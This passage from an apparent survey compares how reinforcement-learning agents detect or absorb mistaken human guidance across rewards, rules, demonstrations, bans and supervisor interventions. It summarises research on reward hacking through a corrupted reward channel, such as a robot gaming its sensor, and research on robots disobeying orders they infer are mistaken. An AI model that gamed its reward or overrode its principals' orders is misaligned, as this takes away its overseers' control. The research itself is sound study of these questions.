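A cost limit of zero on trips to the left can be more informative than a ban. If the agent goes left early in training, while the penalty is still low, it finds the reward of 10. The penalty then has to reach 8 before the agent stops going left, so the designer can see that the rule gives up 8 in reward per trip. That doesn't prove the rule wrong, since a justified rule can also give up a lot of reward. The agent also had to break the rule for the designer to learn this.

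A partial program that leaves out the best behaviour has the same effect as a ban. Parr and Russell proved that their learner converges to the best policy the program allows and computes that policy's true value. Designers can trust this value, but they can't tell from it that a better policy exists outside the program. An agent whose program omits the left door correctly learns that its policy is worth 2, and its prediction errors shrink to zero. In the maze, the agent's simple wall-following routine got stuck on some obstacles, while its routine for backing away could get round all of them. Without the second routine, the agent would have learned accurate values for worse routes.

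*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* by Dietterich describes MAXQ, a method in which the designer divides a task into subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. In his example, a robot has to leave a room by either of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, with a reward of −1 per move. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. Because the subtask "leave the room" gives both doors the same value, a robot 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper one takes the lower door and needs 8 moves instead of 6. The hierarchy allows the shorter route, but the subtask's goal makes the robot reject it. Giving the upper door a value of −2 and the lower door −6 would fix this, but the designer would have to know those values already.

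Dietterich also describes a check that can expose such losses. With a complete model of the environment, the designer can test in each state whether some other action, followed by the current policy, would do better. Howard proved in 1960 that if a policy isn't optimal, such an action exists in at least one state. In the hall, going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 2, so the check finds the mistake there. A second version needs no model and uses only the values MAXQ has learned, but it can miss the loss because it compares only actions that the hierarchy contains. The first version needs a model that covers the left-hand room, and an agent that has never been there can't provide one.

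A designer can avoid the problem by adding ready-made routines to the ordinary actions instead of replacing them. Sutton, Precup and Singh showed that an agent with both still converges to the optimal policy, but the added routines may slow it down.

### Missing and overly loose limits

Suppose every trip through the left door breaks a vase, and nobody thought to forbid that. The agent earns 10 per trip, and nothing it computes reflects the broken vases. If the designer does limit broken vases but sets the limit too high, the constraint's multiplier falls to zero. It would also be zero under a correct limit that the agent had no reason to exceed, so a zero multiplier doesn't show whether the limit is correct. Someone has to compare the number of broken vases with the number people will accept.

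*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a reward that doesn't capture what its designers wanted.

In a hierarchy of subtasks, a loosely defined one can keep the agent from finishing. Dietterich's robot could loop forever if the designer let it move west and defined the second subtask as complete when the robot reached the goal or left the room. The robot would enter the second room to complete the first subtask, then go back through the nearest door to complete the second. This mistake is at least easy to notice, because the robot loses 1 point per move and never reaches the goal.

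A shield can also be too loose because its model is wrong. If the inflow to the water tank could really reach 4 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 12 litres and cause an overflow. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the solver counts the game as won if the environment does something the model rules out. From then on, the shield allows every action and so gives no protection, although a designer who monitors it can tell that the model was wrong.

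*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) compared the effects of different errors on a planner that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving a square workspace. A conventional planner came within 0.21 of the goal but went 0.85 deep into the obstacle. The researchers then tested constrained planners that used exact distances to the obstacle and boundary, distances predicted by a neural network, or predictions from the same network trained on only half the workspace. Two further versions used exact distances with random noise of 0.35 added, and exact distances with a model that had an 80% error in speed. Errors in the distances made the planner too cautious. The error in speed made it overconfident, and it broke each constraint several times. The results cover five random seeds.

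Random noise may make a planner more cautious because a path has to look safe at every point. Suppose a path has 20 points, each 0.5 from the obstacle, and every distance reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.35. The chance that at least one point appears to be inside the obstacle is about 80%. Averaging repeated readings would remove this error, but a planner that rejects a path after one bad reading makes the error worse.

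Several newer shields learn their model of the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-estimates the model and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield that allows for uncertainty in the learned model. These methods can correct a designer's false beliefs about how the environment behaves, but the designer still decides what counts as unsafe.

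### Limits that cannot all be met

If one person bans the left door and another bans the right, the agent has no allowed action in the hall. A solver can detect this before the agent moves, because no strategy satisfies both bans, but its output doesn't show which ban to drop.

With cost limits, the conflict shows up in the prices. Suppose one person wants the agent to go left on at most 30% of trips and another wants it to go right on at most 50%. The agent takes one door per trip, so the two shares must add up to 100%, but the limits add up to only 80%. If the agent goes left on a share $p$ of trips, the learner updates the two prices by

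$$\lambda_L \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_L + \eta\,(p - 0.3)\big), \qquad \lambda_R \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_R + \eta\,(1 - p - 0.5)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Whatever $p$ is, the sum of the prices rises by at least $0.2\,\eta$ per update. With $\eta = 0.1$, it is at least 20 after 1,000 updates and keeps growing.

The agent's behaviour still settles. It switches doors whenever $\lambda_L - \lambda_R$ crosses 8, and ends up going left on 40% of trips and right on 60%, exceeding each limit by 10 percentage points. If the second person had allowed 80% of trips to the right, $\lambda_L$ would instead have settled near 8 and $\lambda_R$ near 0.

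The same thing happens in larger problems. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that if no policy can satisfy the constraints, the multiplier becomes infinite. For linear programs, *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* (2021) shows that the direction in which the multipliers diverge proves that the constraints conflict. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) presents an algorithm that detects such conflicts and finds a policy that breaks the limits as little as possible. The algorithm requires a known model of the environment.

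Much of the theory assumes that constraints don't conflict. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) lists as a standard condition that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. This is often reasonable for budgets, because the agent can always spend nothing. Once the penalty on spending is high enough, the agent stops overspending and the penalty falls again. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) explains that other constraints are much more likely to conflict, since they can push a decision in opposite directions and doing nothing may leave no room to spare.

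A designer can misread the penalty weights. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) describes oscillation as an inherent drawback of the method, so a weight that keeps going up and down isn't evidence that the constraints conflict. A steady rise is better evidence, but the weight also rises while an agent is still learning to obey a limit it could meet.

Some learners also cap their multipliers, as in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With a cap of 50 in the example above, the left door's multiplier would stay at 50 and the right door's would settle near 42. The agent would then go left on half its trips, which meets the second person's limit but exceeds the first person's by 20 points. The cap and the sizes of the prizes produce this result, without anyone choosing to favour the second person.

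### Bans inferred from demonstrations

People often follow constraints they never state, so researchers have tried to infer them from what demonstrators avoid. Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator but assumes the learner already knows the reward. Adding a constraint makes some trajectories impossible and the remaining ones more probable. The learner looks for the constraint that rules out the trajectories with the highest total probability without ruling out any demonstration.

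If the learner could choose any ban, it would forbid everything that nobody had demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore made their learner add one small ban at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature, and stop when the next ban hardly improved the fit to the demonstrations.

Suppose the learner knows both prizes and sees the mistaken person go right once. That trip has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 without a ban and 1 if the left door is banned, so a single trip is strong evidence for a ban that nobody made. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the person wanted the smaller prize. Here the reward is fixed, so the learner can only explain the trip by a ban, even if the cause was a false belief or a habit.

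One demonstration of going left would rule out the ban, because the method accepts only bans that are consistent with every demonstration. One careless demonstrator can therefore prevent the method from finding a real ban. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax this requirement in future work.

In their simulated nine-by-nine grid, the share of false bans fell as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold for adding bans, the learned bans fitted the data closely but included many false ones. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. The learner correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also banned three one-foot squares outside it. More demonstrations can remove false bans on squares that people happened to miss, but not on squares that everyone avoids out of habit.

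Even perfect demonstrators can give a learner the wrong idea of what is dangerous. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that methods that infer constraints from demonstrations recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. For example, a lorry driver avoids the cliff edge and the stretch of road before it where it would be too late to brake. A constraint learned from that driver would be too strict for a car with better brakes.

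Inferred constraints can also fail to make an agent safer. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compared five methods that learn from demonstrations with an ordinary reinforcement learner on simulated robot tasks, using pessimistic estimates of cost and reward. On one navigation task, four of the five methods had higher costs (63.40 to 78.23) than the ordinary learner (51.36). The fifth had a lower cost, 36.93, but its reward was only 3.42, compared with 27.26 for the ordinary learner. On another task, the best method cut the cost from 396.58 to 6.30 and kept a little under half the reward.

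*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) describes a method that reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with an earlier method on five simulated tasks. Violations could be counted because each simulation contained a true constraint, hidden from the learner. Outside a simulation, a designer who has to infer the constraint has no known true constraint to check against.

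### Supervisors who step in

A supervisor can also impose a constraint by taking over when a robot seems about to make a mistake. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, argue that people are often better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right to intervene, but the car shouldn't learn to drive that way. Their learner therefore receives no task reward, only −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, so it learns to avoid situations in which people intervene.

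The experiments used simulated supervisors of varying skill. On a walking task where a very good policy scores 100, a learner whose supervisor scored about 20 reached 102.9. DAgger, which copies the supervisor's corrections, reached 12.4. But when the same poor supervisor intervened at random, the first learner reached 19.1.

Luo and colleagues then varied how well the supervisor judged when to intervene, separately from how well the supervisor could walk. The table shows the learner's average score.

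| Supervisor's own score | Poor judgement | Moderate judgement | Good judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 109.0 |
| About 20 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 102.9 |

On average, a clumsy supervisor with good judgement produced a better learner than a skilled one with poor judgement, although the results behind the 78.9 average varied widely between runs. The method also worked with a real person supervising a robot arm, which learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole and succeeded in all 20 test attempts.

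This method does not handle the kind of mistake the person in the hall makes. They stop the agent at the left door every time, so going left earns −1 and going right earns 0. The agent learns to go right, and the interventions stop. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, the intervention rate also fell as the agent improved, so a designer who tracked only that rate would think the training had succeeded.

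A robot that also has a task reward can treat interventions as a limit on how far it may depart from what people do. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, set this limit separately for each state:

$$\lVert \pi(s) - \beta(s) \rVert \le \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s).$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the robot's action, $\beta(s)$ is the average human action, $\sigma_\beta(s)$ measures how much people's actions vary, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The robot has to stay close to the average human action where people act consistently, but it can rely more on the task reward where their actions vary, as they did in the parts of a task that needed high precision. In real manipulation tasks, the method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time a leading earlier method needed.

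This rule handles random error well, but it gives the most weight to a mistake that people repeat. If everyone steers the robot to the right-hand door, $\sigma_\beta$ is zero in the hall and the robot has no freedom to go left. However, the method learns a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. If the robot had already found both prizes, the multiplier in the hall would have to grow large enough to outweigh the difference of 8, so a designer could check it for a disagreement between the people and the task reward.

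## Which mistakes a learner can detect

A learner can detect a mistake in a person's guidance only if the guidance disagrees with something else the learner has, such as task reward, other guidance from the same person, guidance from someone else, or a model of how people behave. Everything a learner computes comes from its data and its built-in assumptions. If the data would be the same whether the person was right or wrong, and the assumptions allow both, the learner will compute the same results either way and can't detect the mistake.

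A learner can detect a disagreement without being able to tell who is wrong. When a rule conflicts with an agent's experience, the slack variables measure the conflict but don't show what caused it. Sometimes nobody is wrong, as when Cobot's users liked different things.

### A lone teacher and an untested ban

Suppose a TAMER agent in the hall has no prizes to learn from, and its only teacher always mistakenly praises the right-hand door. The agent would receive the same praise if that door were better, so it can't detect the mistake from more praise. The teacher's manner may not help either, since the mistaken participants in Scherf and colleagues' colour experiment showed no hesitation.

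The same teacher's choices elsewhere are more useful for detecting a mistake. Suppose a building has ten halls, each with a prize worth 10 and a prize worth 2, and the agent knows where the prizes are. The teacher picks the 10 in nine halls and the 2 in the tenth. A learner that assumes the teacher wants the same thing in every hall can tell that something is odd about the tenth. Without that assumption, the learner can't rule out that the teacher prefers the smaller prize there.

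An agent banned from opening the left door never detects that the ban is a mistake, because it never observes the reward behind the door. Evidence contradicting the ban could come from a window between the hall and the left-hand room, which would let the agent see the reward without opening the door, or from a record of trips made before the ban.

### Rewards that may be corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave a formal version of this argument. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes only

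$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. It can represent a software bug, a broken sensor or a supervisor's misjudgement. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the highest possible reading. *Regret* measures the damage as how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the truth.

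If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in all cases. Any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption makes the agent observe the same rewards as in the original, so the agent can't tell the two worlds apart.

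This applies to the two doors once we divide the prizes by 10, so that the agent observes 1 on the left and 0.2 on the right. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0 and 0.8. An agent that always goes left loses nothing in the first world and 0.8 per trip in the mirror world, and the reverse is true for an agent that always goes right. An agent that tosses a coin loses an average of 0.4 per trip in both worlds, and no agent can guarantee a smaller loss.

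Everitt and colleagues next assumed that at most $q$ states were corrupt. They also made the environment easy by letting the agent reach every state and stay there, and by giving many states high rewards. Even then, they constructed cases with just two corrupt states in which an agent missed almost all the true reward it could have earned. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the worst-case regret in the long run was 0.99 per step. This held even for an agent that treated the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. After visiting every state, it settled on the one that looked best, which could be corrupt.

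If an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, it has nothing to check a false reading against. It can avoid this problem if it also gets information about that state while in other states. For example, a robot that can't trust its reward sensor in the shower can ask someone, when it is in the kitchen, whether standing in the shower is worthwhile.

Everitt and colleagues assumed that whether reward information is corrupted depends on the agent's state when it receives it, and that at most $q$ states are corrupt. They proved that the agent can then learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. With more than $2q$ states, most of the observations are correct. For example, if at most one state is corrupt, observing each reward from three states is enough.

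A vote among places works for faults tied to a place, but the mistaken person holds the same false belief everywhere and will recommend the right-hand door whether the agent asks in the hall, the street or the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way. They suggest analysing irrational or mistaken supervisors under other assumptions. A designer could hold the vote among people instead, but it would fail if most of them had learned where the prizes were before the swap.

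An agent can also limit the damage without detecting any mistakes. A *quantilising* agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of choosing the state with the highest observed reward. In the easy environments, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this keeps the long-run regret to about 0.06 per step. The method relies on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, so it wouldn't help in a hall with two doors.

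### When no known goal explains the person

A learner with a model of how people behave can detect a problem even without task reward or a second teacher. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used such a model to let a robot infer that its list of possible goals was incomplete.

Their robot arm carried a cup to a table. It used three features to describe what a person might want: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A goal $\theta$ is a set of weights on these features, and it gives each path $x$ a cost $C_\theta(x)$. The robot used the noisily rational model of a demonstrator, in which a path's probability is proportional to $e^{-\beta\,C_\theta(x)}$. A high $\beta$ means the person follows the goal closely.

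Many learners fix $\beta$ in advance, but this robot estimates it together with $\theta$. If the best estimate of $\beta$ is low for every goal, the person probably cares about something the robot has no feature for. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. The weights must have a fixed overall size for the values of $\beta$ to be comparable, because doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ gives the same probabilities.

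Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they had to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high $\beta$ from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they had to keep it away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature, $\beta$ was low for every goal. The test failed when the person was in a different position, where some paths that avoided them also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently inferred from those paths that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence fell when it used all 12 demonstrations together, because other people had ignored the laptop.

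This calculation is too slow for corrections that a person makes by pushing the arm as it moves. The robot therefore compares the push, $u$, with the smallest push, $u^*$, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down, so the difference is small and $\hat\beta$ is high. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, they probably weren't trying to lower it. The robot learns less from a push when a low $\hat\beta$ suggests that the known features don't explain it.

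In a user study with 12 participants, Bobu and colleagues compared this robot with one that learned fully from every push. The new method significantly lowered regret when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, and made no significant difference when the robot had the feature. Participants also noticed less unintended learning. They didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense, since ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot what the person meant.

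Whether this method would detect the false belief about the doors depends on which goals the robot considers. If "get the right-hand prize" is one of them, it fits every trip perfectly, and the robot learns the wrong goal with high confidence. If every goal it considers favours larger prizes and the robot knows where the prizes are, none of them fits and $\beta$ drops to zero. A shorter list of goals can therefore expose more mistakes, but the robot can't tell whether the person has a false belief or a goal missing from the list. Bobu and colleagues note that a richer set of goals makes it easier to explain an input by a goal the person doesn't have.

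### When to overrule an order

Once a robot has a model of what someone wants, it may conclude that an order is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when the robot should disobey such an order. In each round, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot doesn't know the person's goal but can infer it from the orders. The person knows the goal but makes random errors, mostly when choosing between actions of similar value.

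With a correct model, the best robot gets at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys, and more if the person makes errors. As it learns the person's goal, it comes to obey only correct orders. It takes longer to learn what an erratic person wants, but it eventually gains more by disobeying that person than by disobeying a careful one.

In the building with ten halls, suppose the person orders the robot to take the prize of 10 nine times and then orders it to take the prize of 2. The goal that best fits these orders puts a positive weight on prize size, so the robot disobeys the last order. That is the right choice if the person made a mistake. But if opening the door to the prize of 10 in the last hall breaks a vase, and the robot has no feature for vases, the person was right and the robot should have obeyed.

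Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 10 possible actions. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but eventually gained the full advantage over an always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. Extra features make excessive disobedience less likely, but they also make a test like Bobu and colleagues' less sensitive.

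A wrong estimate of the person's error rate can do less harm. If the robot chooses the goal that makes the orders most probable, changing the assumed error rate multiplies all the goal's weights by the same number, so the best action stays the same. The robot that would be optimal with a correct model lacks this protection because it also relies on prior beliefs about the goal, and the assumed error rate determines how easily the orders outweigh those beliefs.

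The more robust robot can also check for missing features. After a single order, it will obey as long as some goal would make that order the best choice. It can therefore follow the first ten orders and check whether its estimate from each order alone would have led to the same action. If the actions often differ, it should keep obeying. For example, suppose prizes of 2, 5 and 10 are available and size is the only feature the robot considers. No weight on size makes the 5 the best choice, so an order to take it shows that a feature is missing. In simulations, robots that used this check did better when features were missing and just as well when none were.

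An order to take the 2 instead of the 10 is consistent with wanting small prizes, so the check would reveal neither the vase nor the false belief about the doors.

### How good the model of people has to be

No model of human behaviour is perfect, and even a small error in it can greatly distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every possible reward. The squared error in the inferred reward weights still exceeds half its maximum possible value. The demonstrator departs from the model only in a tiny range around the recorded actions, which barely changes the behaviour overall but distorts the inference because the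 learner relies on those actions.

Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way. Hong and colleagues also proved a reassuring result for smoother behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the true reward weights and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. The model's error, $D$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual policy $\pi^*$ and the modelled policy $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ comes from the smoothness condition, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward weights. Under that condition, halving $D$ halves the bound on the squared error in the inferred weights.

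Their experiments supported the optimistic result, because the inferred reward became more accurate as the model came closer to the demonstrators' actual behaviour. Some of the simulated demonstrators underestimated the risk of slipping in a grid world or cared too much about immediate rewards. The 10 human demonstrators, who played a video game about landing a spacecraft, tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways.

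The same analysis covers false beliefs, but the bound grows with the difference between what the person thinks an action will do and what it actually does. The bound can be useful for someone who slightly misjudges gravity. The person in the hall has the two doors reversed, which is the largest possible error, so the bound offers no useful protection. Hong and colleagues warn that a designer who relies on the guarantee when the smoothness condition fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

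### Comparing kinds of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compared demonstrations, choices between two paths, and emergency stops in simulated grid worlds. They varied the rationality level $\beta$ of the simulated people and compared a learner that assumed $\beta = 1$ with one that estimated $\beta$. To estimate $\beta$, they gave the person four goals known to the learner and collected five pieces of feedback on each. The learner could then compare the person's choices with what the person was trying to achieve.

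Estimating $\beta$ helped most when people were very erratic. Assuming too much rationality did more harm than assuming too little. For example, a learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ in the hall expects someone who wants the prize of 10 to make almost no mistakes, so it nearly rules out that goal after seeing the person go through the wrong door once.

The most informative kind of feedback also depended on $\beta$, even when all three kinds had the same $\beta$. Demonstrations were most informative when people were highly rational, and comparisons were most informative when people were erratic. Ghosal and colleagues explain that a person demonstrating almost at random can choose from a huge number of paths, many of which reveal little about the goal. With comparisons, the learner can select two paths that make either answer useful.

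Estimating $\beta$ also helped with some systematic errors, such as short-sightedness. It didn't help when simulated people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, which is the bias most like the false belief about the doors. In a study with seven real people, the estimate improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give by using slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly.

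*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison, covering ten simulated environments and six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description scored a group of similar moments instead of a whole clip. The researchers generated datasets of 10,000 clips or descriptions and added random noise to the feedback.

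In two simulated tasks, running and walking, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy to noise than rewards learned from descriptions did. Rewards learned from demonstrations matched the true reward less well to begin with, but noise affected them less. A less accurate reward didn't always produce a worse agent, and moderate noise sometimes helped, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mainly affects judgments between close options, so the reward model may learn mostly from clearer differences. Averaging the rewards from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind in the running task, but did no better than the average single kind in the walking task.

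It is hard to tell whether the noise was equally severe for each kind of feedback, because the researchers scaled it to the ten-point range for ratings and to the normal variation in states and movements for demonstrations. Neither comparison gave the learner a task reward or included rules and bans, so neither can show whether the same false belief does more harm as praise, a rule, a demonstration or a ban.

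The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a person watching a robot near lava could either correct its path or switch it off. A learner that considered why the person chose one over the other ruled out more possible rewards than a learner that ignored the choice. The advantage disappeared when the person chose at random.

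### The main designs compared

In the table, a contradictory error is a conflict between people or among one person's instructions. "Detected" means some quantity reveals a problem, even if the learner can't tell who is wrong. "Repaired" means the agent ends up choosing correctly.

| Channel and design | Random error | Systematic error | Contradictory error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: bonus added to task reward | Averaged out: the bonus shrinks but still favours the right action | Absorbed if the bonus is large enough: the agent stores only the total | Absorbed: opposite bonuses merge into one total |
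| Reward: potentials, or separate values that fade | Repaired: the extra reward cancels or fades | Repaired if the agent tries both options: task reward decides | Repaired if the agent tries both options: task reward decides |
| Reward: human judgements alone | Averaged out if people judge the same thing often enough | Absorbed: the learner has nothing to compare the judgements with | Detected: predictions stay poor, although random errors look the same |
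| Advice: labels with a fixed consistency | Averaged out: correct labels outnumber wrong ones | Absorbed if the labels keep the agent from trying the better option | Averaged out: opposite labels cancel |
| Advice: labels with consistency estimated from task reward | Averaged out: unreliable teachers get less weight | Detected where the agent knows the task: the estimate falls | Detected where the agent knows the task: it can see which teacher is right |
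| Advice: rules with slack variables | Same as systematic: a person states a rule only once | Detected if the agent has tried both options: the rule needs slack | Detected: at least one rule needs slack |
| Advice: rules with adjustable conditions | Same as systematic: a person states a rule only once | Repaired if examples show where the threshold belongs | Repaired if the examples favour one rule |
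| Advice: order of exploration only | Repaired in small tasks: the agent tries everything | Repaired in small tasks: the agent also tries what the person warned against | Repaired in small tasks: the agent finds out for itself |
| Demonstration: cloning | Averaged out if the clone takes the most common action | Absorbed: copying the mistake lowers the loss | Absorbed: two opinions look like two styles |
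| Demonstration: inferred reward | Averaged out: the model allows for slips | Absorbed if some goal fits the mistake, detected if none does | Detected if the learner estimates $\beta$: no single goal fits everyone |
| Demonstration: sorted by results | Repaired: poor results expose the slips | Repaired if at least one attempt used the better option | Repaired: the results show which option is better |
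| Constraint: ban or shield | Same as systematic: a single ban takes full effect | Absorbed: the agent never sees what the ban costs | Detected: the solver finds no allowed action |
| Constraint: limit on average cost | Averaged out: the limit applies to the average | Detected if the limit is too strict and the agent has seen the better option, absorbed if it is too loose | Detected: the penalties keep rising |
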